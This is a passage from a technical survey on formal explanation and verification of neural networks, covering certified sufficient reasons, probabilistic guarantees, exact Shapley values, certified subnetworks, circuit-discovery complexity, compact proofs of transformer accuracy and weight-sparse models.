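Without a time limit, both methods process the pixels in the same order and reach the same reason, so one method's reasons are smaller only because it gets further in the available time. Explaining one traffic sign still took almost three hours on average. Anchors, a popular sampling method, took about a second or less per image, but at most 25 per cent of its explanations were sufficient.

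These methods still try the pixels in a fixed order. Testing each pixel separately, in parallel, and then freeing all that passed would be unsound. For example, when each input can move by 0.3 from (1, 1), x1 and x2 both pass on their own, but freeing them together lets the prediction change.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the linear bounds from bound propagation. In the same region, f is at least x1 + x2 − 1. This bound is 1 at (1, 1), which is 0.5 above the threshold. Freeing either input can lower the bound by 0.3, so the program can free one of them but not both. If the inputs can move by only 0.2, the total loss is 0.4 and the program can free both. With many features and several rival classes, choosing the largest set whose total loss stays within every margin is a knapsack problem. The program then computes tighter bounds on a smaller region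 and repeats the process to free more features.

The resulting reason may be larger than necessary because the bounds are loose. To find how many features could be unnecessary, FAME frees each remaining feature in turn, together with those already free, and attacks the network. If the attack changes the prediction, that feature has to stay. For example, if a reason has 60 features and attacks show that 50 must stay, at most ten are unnecessary, and VeriX+ can check these ten exactly. Boumazouza and colleagues report smaller reasons and shorter running times than VeriX+ alone, and also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on CIFAR-10.

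### Large reasons and probabilistic guarantees

Even the best explanation in the table for the digit classifier had 204 pixels, which is hard for a person to read. A strict guarantee can require many features because a single rare counterexample breaks it. A common response is to accept a guarantee that holds with probability at least δ for random values of the free features. In the perceptron example, {x1} keeps the prediction positive in seven of eight completions, so it is enough for δ = 0.85.

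This relaxation makes reasons smaller but can make them harder to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats many kinds of explanation as the same task of finding a small set of features S whose value v(S) is at least δ. For a sufficient reason, v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are fixed. Whether the task is tractable depends largely on how v changes as S grows.

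The most important property is monotonicity, which means that fixing another feature never lowers v. With δ = 1, a set that passes still passes when it gains a feature, and that is why the deletion algorithm works. For smaller δ, this can fail. Suppose a model is positive when its two inputs are equal, and each input is independently 1 with probability 0.1. The table gives the value for the input (1, 1), and the average value over all inputs drawn from the same distribution:

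| Fixed features | Value for (1, 1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.705 |
| Either one | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For δ = 0.8, the deletion algorithm at (1, 1) starts with both features fixed. Freeing either one lowers the value to 0.10, so the algorithm keeps both, although the empty set would have been enough. With the averages, it frees one feature, gets a value of 0.82 and correctly stops.

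A global reason has to preserve the model's predictions only on average, and Bassan and colleagues prove that this average is always monotone. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find a minimal global reason for a decision tree with independent features. The same holds for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including a neural network, if the distribution is a fixed data set. But finding a minimal probabilistic reason for a single prediction is NP-hard for decision trees even when all inputs are equally likely, and for neural networks even with a fixed data set.

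Two further properties help approximate the smallest reasons. In the table, the first fixed feature raises the average by 0.115 and the second by 0.18. Global sufficient reasons have such growing gains, called supermodularity, when the features are independent. Global contrastive reasons have shrinking gains, called submodularity. For contrastive reasons, adding the most useful feature at each step gives a set that is at most a factor larger than the smallest one, and this factor grows with the logarithm of the number of data points. For sufficient reasons, the factor also depends on how strongly the features interact. No such bounded approximation exists for single predictions of neural networks unless P = NP, even if the data set contains only one point.

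These positive results don't solve the rejected applicant's problem. A global reason shows which features usually determine the bank's decisions, but different features may have determined this one. With a fixed data set, the guarantee also depends on how well the data represent future applicants.

### Unrealistic inputs

Another objection is that a strict guarantee covers inputs that never occur. If a program lets a person's age and years of work experience vary independently, it must consider a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. A feature may then stay in the reason only to exclude cases that cannot occur.

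Most of the image experiments let each feature move only a small distance, which avoids many such cases but also changes what the explanation means. If a pixel is free to move by 0.01, a larger change to it could still alter the prediction. The explanation identifies pixels that matter for robustness near this image, which may not be the pixels that make it look like a 7.

A program can instead restrict the check to inputs that satisfy a description of realistic data. This removes possible counterexamples, so existing reasons stay sufficient and smaller ones may appear. But the smaller reasons can include features that the model doesn't use. Suppose that in realistic inputs to the two-input network, x1 is always at least as large as x2. At (1, 1), {x2} then becomes a sufficient reason, but only because fixing x2 = 1 forces x1 to be 1 as well.

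Describing realistic inputs can also make an easy model hard to explain. For example, a decision tree might test only x1, while a logical formula defines which inputs are realistic. For an input with x1 = 1, the empty set is a sufficient reason if no realistic input has x1 = 0. Checking this means deciding whether the formula has a solution with x1 = 0, which is coNP-hard even for this tree. If a second neural network recognises realistic inputs, the verifier has to analyse both networks together.

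### Many reasons for one prediction

An input can have exponentially many minimal reasons. Suppose a model has 20 pairs of yes-or-no features and is positive if at least one feature in each pair is 1. If all the features are 1, any choice of one feature from each pair is a minimal reason. There are 2²⁰ such reasons, or about a million, and they all have the smallest possible size. A bank that has to give one reason could pick the one that suits it best.

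Contrastive sets give a partial answer. A feature appears in some minimal reason exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive set, so a program can list every feature that could matter without listing every reason. A feature belongs to every reason exactly when changing it alone can alter the prediction, which a single verification query can check. In the example with 20 pairs, every feature could matter, but none belongs to every reason.

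### Exact Shapley values

Shapley values give each feature a share of the difference between a model's output and its average output, rather than choosing one reason for the output. A feature's share is the average change in the expected output when that feature is fixed at its value in the input, taken over every possible order of fixing the features one at a time.

In the loan example, suppose all eight combinations of the three conditions are equally likely. The bank approves five of them, so the average output is 0.625. For the applicant who meets all three conditions, the output is 1, which is 0.375 above the average. The house contributes about 0.208 of that difference, and the job and the absence of debts contribute about 0.083 each. These numbers measure average influence and don't show that the house alone guarantees approval.

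With 30 features, a direct calculation has to consider more than a billion subsets. Marzouk and colleagues show that the calculation is much easier for tensor trains. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, and a tensor network represents a large table as many small ones with shared indices, like the factors of a graphical model. In a tensor train, the small tables form a chain.

If both the model and the input distribution are tensor trains, the Shapley calculation can also be written as a chain of small tables. The weight of each set in the average depends only on how many features it contains, so the chain needs to carry only a count. A program can multiply the tables from one end to the other in polynomial time. With enough processors, it can multiply neighbouring tables in pairs, so a chain of 1,024 tables takes only ten rounds. Decision trees, tree ensembles and linear models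 can all be converted into tensor trains efficiently. For general tensor networks, where the tables need not form a chain, the Shapley calculation is #P-hard.

The distribution can include dependencies between features, but the usual form of Shapley values that Marzouk and colleagues compute doesn't fully use them. It fixes the values of some features and draws the rest independently of the fixed ones, so it can still evaluate impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience.

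Exact Shapley values are hard to compute even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs. They can be easier to compute for binarized networks with narrow layers and low neuron thresholds. Marzouk and colleagues convert such a network into a tensor train in time proportional to R^W times a polynomial in the number of layers and inputs, where R is the neuron threshold and W is the largest layer width. With R = 4, R^W is 1,024 for five neurons per layer and about 10¹² for 20.

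The running time grows only polynomially with depth, so a narrow network can have many layers. Limiting depth doesn't help if the layers can be wide, because one hidden layer is enough to encode a logical formula.

For ReLU networks, by contrast, Barceló and colleagues prove that some explanation queries are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones, using a finer measure of complexity than classes such as NP. The two results concern different models and different queries, so neither width nor depth alone determines how hard a network is to explain.

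## Exact queries about subnetworks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. They often look for a small subnetwork that seems responsible for one behaviour. To test a candidate, they keep its neurons or connections, remove the rest, and check whether the behaviour remains. They can then use a program to try to determine exactly what the subnetwork computes, or whether its output matches the whole network's for every input in a region.

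Working out what a small subnetwork computes can take little computation. A subnetwork with 16 ReLU neurons has at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of active and inactive neurons, so an algorithm can find its exact output bounds by solving at most that many linear programs, however large the original network was. Checking that the subnetwork matches the whole network is harder because the algorithm has to analyze both at once.

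For example, removing the second hidden neuron from the two-input network leaves

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

This subnetwork, g, gives the same output as the full network f at three of the four corners of the unit square. At the fourth, (1, 0), f is 1 and g is 0, so someone who tested only the other three would miss the difference.

The two functions are closer near (1, 1). If each input can move by at most 0.25 inside the square, both outputs lie between 0.5 and 1, so they differ by at most 0.5. Comparing the functions on the same input gives a tighter bound, because their difference is exactly ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most 0.25 in this region.

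### Agreement over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural network verifier to make this comparison. They call a subnetwork input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a region. They set each removed part to a fixed value, such as zero. In the example, g is input-robust for δ = 0.25 near (1, 1). If the removed neuron is fixed at 0.125 instead of 0, a tolerance of 0.125 is enough.

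To turn this into a verification query, a program combines the full network and a copy of the subnetwork into one larger network that gives both the same input. The verifier then searches the region for an input on which their outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that none exists, the subnetwork is input-robust.

Fixing the values of removed neurons is a weakness, because a removed neuron might never output zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second property, patching robustness, which fixes the input and varies the removed parts. The subnetwork receives one of a few reference inputs, and the removed parts take any values they could produce together on a single input in the region. The subnetwork's output must stay within δ of the full network's output for the reference input. At (1, 1), f is 1. The removed neuron can take any value from 0 to 0.25 in the nearby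 region, so the subnetwork's output lies between 1 and 1.25, again within 0.25 of f. If the region is the whole square, the removed neuron can reach 1, and the difference can be as large as 1.

The encoding for this property again pairs the full network with a copy of the subnetwork, but gives them different inputs. The copy receives the reference input, while the full network receives a varying input and passes the values of the removed parts to the copy. These values all come from the full network's single input, so the verifier doesn't have to consider combinations of values that cannot occur.

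Bounds on an input-robust subnetwork also hold for the full network once they are loosened by δ, but δ can again be too large for them to be useful. Near (1, 1), g is at least 0.5, so with a tolerance of 0.25 we can prove only that f is at least 0.25. The prediction does stay positive there, but this bound isn't enough to show it.

### What certification costs

To find small subnetworks, Hadad and colleagues use the deletion algorithm from the previous section, with neurons or filters in place of input features. One version removes a component if the outputs stay close enough on sampled inputs. The other removes it only if α,β-CROWN proves that they stay close throughout the region. The tests covered handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). For each dataset, both versions produced one subnetwork for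 each of 100 batches of images:

| Dataset | Size, sampled | Input-robust, sampled | Time, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified subnetworks were input-robust, which was guaranteed because the search never removes a component without a proof. On every dataset, more than half of the sampled subnetworks were not robust. Certification made the subnetworks only slightly larger, by at most about three components on average, but it took about 2,000 times as long as sampling on MNIST.

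For patching robustness, the comparison was with subnetworks chosen by fixing the removed parts at zero or at their average values:

| Dataset | Robust, zeros | Robust, averages | Size, zeros | Size, averages | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
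| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 176 s |

Average values are often used instead of zeros because they are more typical of the network's behaviour, but here they were no more reliable overall. On MNIST, the certified subnetworks were also the smallest.

Subnetwork sizes are given in neurons for MNIST but in whole convolutional filters for the other datasets. A filter applies the same weights at many positions in the image. If it covers 16 × 16 positions, it contains 256 neurons, and a subnetwork of 19 such filters has almost 5,000. Computing the subnetwork's own output bounds can therefore still take a lot of computation when the number of filters is small. Treating each filter as a unit keeps the number of queries manageable, but it doesn't identify which neurons within a filter matter.

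The networks were standard vision models from verification research. Each query involves the full network and a copy of part of it, so the method is limited to sizes that verifiers can handle.

### Four kinds of minimal subnetwork

A subnetwork can be minimal in four ways, which Hadad and colleagues illustrate with a small Boolean network. Its six components compute

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, v6 = 0,

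and the network outputs the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, and so do v4 and v5, so the output is always x2. A subnetwork is faithful here if it also outputs x2 for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a known component whose removal breaks faithfulness | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6} |
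| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful subnetwork has fewer components | {v1} |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because removing v1 makes it unfaithful, even though v6 does nothing. Hadad and colleagues' example is the first five components, but that set is also locally minimal. In {v1, v2, v3}, removing v2 or v3 alone leaves an unmatched x1, but removing both leaves only v1, which is faithful.

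The deletion algorithm does not find a smallest subnetwork in this example. Starting from the whole network, it can remove v6, but removing any other single component changes the output. Whatever order it tries the components in, it therefore returns five, although one would be enough.

The algorithm fails because the test for faithfulness is not monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful subnetwork can make it unfaithful. Here {v1} is faithful but {v1, v2} is not. The test for a strict sufficient reason is always monotone, but in a subnetwork one component can cancel the effect of another, so removing only one of the two can make the subnetwork unfaithful.

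Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness makes the test monotone under two conditions. The region for the removed parts must contain the region for the inputs, and the set of reachable activations must be closed under mixing. If some neurons take their values from one input and the rest from another, a single input must also produce that combination.

Few ordinary networks are likely to meet the second condition exactly. In the two-input network, the first hidden neuron outputs 1 at (1, 1) and the second outputs 1 at (1, 0), but no input in the square makes both output 1. In a deep network, the values in one layer determine those in the next, so mixing layer values from different inputs usually gives a combination that no single input can produce.

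Monotonicity also matters for finding a smallest subnetwork. Hadad and colleagues apply the hitting-set duality used for sufficient reasons to groups of components whose removal breaks the network. If the test is monotone, the size of the smallest hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful subnetwork. Without monotonicity, this bound can fail. In the XOR example, removing any one of the first five components breaks the network, so the bound would be 5, but {v1} is faithful. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, which considered groups of up to three components, no subnetwork was smaller than the bound, and some matched it.

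### How hard it is to find a small subnetwork

Finding a suitable subnetwork is hard even when checking a candidate is easy. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies fully connected networks in which removed neurons output zero. It distinguishes local questions, about one input or a finite set of known inputs, from global questions, about all possible inputs. A subnetwork is sufficient if it reproduces the network's output by itself.

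| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient subnetwork with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient subnetwork | P | open |
| Count the sufficient subnetworks | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive removing any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
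| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | P | open |

For a single input, a program can check whether a subnetwork is sufficient by running the subnetwork once. The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 8 × 10¹² subsets of five neurons. In the global version, checking each candidate is also hard, as it is in the search for a smallest sufficient reason.

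Adolfi and colleagues also ask whether the search becomes easy when certain quantities are small, meaning that its running time is exponential only in those quantities. They prove that it almost certainly does not, even if the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the size of the subnetwork are all small. The network's layers can still be wide, which leaves too many neurons to choose from.

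Unless standard conjectures are false, there is also no efficient algorithm that guarantees a subnetwork within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within a ratio as close to 1 as the user wants. This doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that guarantees, for example, a subnetwork at most ten times the smallest size.

Quasi-minimal subnetworks are much easier to find. A program puts the neurons in some order and considers the subnetworks formed by the first neuron, the first two, and so on. The whole network is sufficient and the empty one normally is not, so at some point adding a single neuron turns an insufficient subnetwork into a sufficient one. Binary search finds such a neuron with about ten checks in a network of 1,000 neurons.

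The result can still be much larger than necessary. In the XOR example, the search returns {v1} if v1 comes first in the sequence. In the reverse order, no subnetwork is faithful until v1 is added at the end, so the search returns the whole network. The only guarantee is that removing v1 makes the subnetwork unfaithful.

Testing redundancy is feasible if the set of neurons is small. For a set of ten neurons, a program can remove each of the 1,024 subsets and run the network each time. The global version is feasible if the number of inputs is also small.

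A subnetwork can look faithful in tests and then fail elsewhere, as the sampled subnetworks of Hadad and colleagues did. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap in worst-case difficulty between local and global questions partly explains this, but such a gap can't show why a particular subnetwork fails. A simpler explanation is that the tests covered too few inputs. The complexity results do explain why replacing those tests with an efficient global search is unlikely to work in general.

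### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

A person who understands how a network works may be able to prove something about it without a search that takes a lot of computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each had a single attention layer that fed directly into the output. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible sequences.

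An attention layer gives each number in the sequence a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average information from all the numbers. In the trained networks, the score depends mostly on the size of the number. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, such as 50 compared with 49. The layer then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers has little effect, as does a direct path from the last number to the output.

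Each proof by Gross and colleagues has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number above the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of that calculation for a particular network. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and compare the proved lower bound with the true accuracy.

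Running the network on every sequence gives the exact accuracy but takes about 10¹⁴ operations. The "cubic" proof is much shorter because it considers only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover [12, 50, 30, 7], for example, it checks sequences such as [12, 50, 12, 7] and [30, 50, 30, 7]. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 30 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. So if the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. This leaves about 64³ combinations of numbers, and the program can reuse most of the calculations between them.

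Shorter proofs avoid going through all the combinations of three numbers by making further approximations, and assume the worst about whatever they leave out. The average results were:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ ≈ 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | 2²¹ ≈ 2 million | 34.9% |
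| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² ≈ 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified scores and a cruder error bound | 2²² ≈ 4 million | 28.4% |

The cubic proof cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than 5 percentage points. The sub-cubic proof cuts the work by a further factor of 16 but loses 25 more points. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so a low figure only means that the proof is weak.

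Separating averages avoids an error, also found in mini-bucket elimination, in which two parts of a calculation use different values of the same variable. Suppose f(y) is 10 at y = 0 and 0 at y = 1, while g(y, z) is about 0 at y = 0 and about 10 at y = 1, and z changes g by at most 1 either way. Then f + g is never below 9. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, because it uses y = 1 for f and y = 0 for g. If the program first moves the average of g for each y into f, f becomes 10 for both values of y, and the remainder of g is never below −1. This gives the exact bound, 9, and the program still never has to consider f and z together.

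This improvement depends on knowing which variables matter in each part of the network. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally required more of this knowledge, and that more accurate explanations tended to give better bounds. The simplified attention scores keep only the dominant pattern in the table of scores, and proofs based on them gave tighter bounds for networks in which this pattern was more dominant. For one group of proofs, the pattern's dominance accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in tightness between networks.

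### Errors that have no known structure

The main obstacle is what the explanation leaves out. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, each close to a simple pattern plus a small remainder. Replacing the whole table with its dominant pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately in the proof requires an error bound that covers the worst way the remainders could combine. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the proved accuracy useless.

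Such a gap can arise even in simple addition. The sum of 10,000 independent errors of +0.001 or −0.001 is typically about 0.1 in size, but a proof that doesn't use their signs has to allow for 10. Multiplying out the matrices would show how the errors combine, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior, though this would give up the guarantee.

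Later papers have extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses it to compare explanations of networks that learn to combine the elements of a finite group. Two earlier papers had explained the same kind of network in incompatible ways. The 2024 paper turned its own explanation and the earlier ones into proofs, and its own gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite this dispute as a reason to agree on criteria for good explanations, and consider compact proofs promising because they take many such criteria into account. (Jaburi had written part of a proof for Gross and colleagues.)

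The networks that find the largest number have no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary neurons that most transformers also contain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies MLPs in networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division. It treats each neuron as a rectangle whose width and height come from the weights, and the rectangles' total area approximates an integral. This is meant to bound the MLP's output without running it on every input. For 10,000 inputs and 65,000 weights, that would replace about 650 million operations with about 75,000.

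For all these proofs, a person has to find the explanation and write an argument that fits the network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models. It outlines how one could, in principle, build a proof from a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes another network's activations as combinations of a few learned features. The same procedure could then apply to any network with a crosscoder. The proof would lose accuracy wherever several features affect the same neuron, because it treats their effects as separate.

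### Networks trained to be sparse

Designers can try to create structure during training instead of looking for it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

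They then searched for small subnetworks that could perform 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They fixed the removed parts at their average values. The subnetworks had about one sixteenth as many connections as subnetworks in dense models that predicted code equally well. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

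Understanding a subnetwork in this detail can reveal errors that the original tests missed. One model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one. Gao and colleagues used this flaw to cause errors in the full model, and the same method worked on dense models of similar ability.

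Proving that no counterexample exists would be much harder than finding one, even for the nine connections that close strings. The main components of that subnetwork have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the subnetwork uses nine. A proof would have to bound what can arrive through the other 32 and the effect of every other part of the model that influences the same output. Sparse weights should make these bounds easier to compute, because fewer signals meet at each neuron. But sparsity doesn't guarantee a low treewidth, because training doesn't control where the zeros fall. The models also use softmax attention and smooth activation functions, so fixing phases would not make them linear.

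Gao and colleagues tested their subnetworks on samples by removing parts, fixing them at their average values, and measuring the effect. They acknowledge that fixing parts at their averages is an imperfect test. No one appears to have published an exact query on a transformer trained to be sparse in this way, so it is unknown how much the sparsity would help a verifier.

Later work still focuses on interpretation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in formal mathematical proofs, with 0 to 90 per cent of their weights set to zero. As its title indicates, conclusions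 about subnetworks can depend on how they are extracted and compared. A verifier could determine whether one of these subnetworks matches its model on a region, but not which comparison is the right one.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they have not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two. In two examples, changing a feature in the sparse model and translating the change moved the dense model's output in the expected direction. An exact result about the sparse model would carry over to the dense one only with a proven bound on the translation error.

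### A verified subnetwork in a modified transformer

The closest published result comes from a different approach, in which the designer rebuilds part of the network so that a solver can check it. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, started with a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small but with piecewise-linear attention and activation functions. He removed its normalisation steps, which involve square roots and division, with little loss of accuracy. He then replaced attention heads with short programs that compute which positions to attend to from the tokens and their positions.

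The resulting subnetwork for closing quotations has three connections. A solver confirmed that, on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the subnetwork always chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program, is unaffected by irrelevant changes to the text, and needs each of its connections for at least some prompts. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

The solver also proved that, for every prompt, the choice stays the same when each entry of the last internal vector before the output changes by at most 0.015. Each possible quotation mark gets a score that is a weighted sum of this vector's entries, so if every entry changes by at most ε, the gap between the two scores shrinks by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. For example, if the gap were 3 and the sum were 150, the choice would be safe for any ε below 0.02.

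This robustness result covers infinitely many vectors. The other results cover only the listed prompts, and a program could also check those by running the subnetwork on each one. Somani found a counterexample outside the list. More importantly, the proofs establish what the rebuilt subnetwork computes, but not that it matches the original transformer.

An experiment on a much smaller transformer, with about 8,000 parameters, shows why this difference matters. Somani replaced an attention head with a program and retrained the network. The network then performed the task correctly but no longer depended on the program, because other parts had taken over. In the larger network, he therefore froze everything outside the installed programs. This prevented training from creating a new way to bypass them, but the original network may already have contained one.

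The method also worked less well on a very similar task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. There, the subnetwork gave the right answer on every prompt only if it kept all 144 attention heads.
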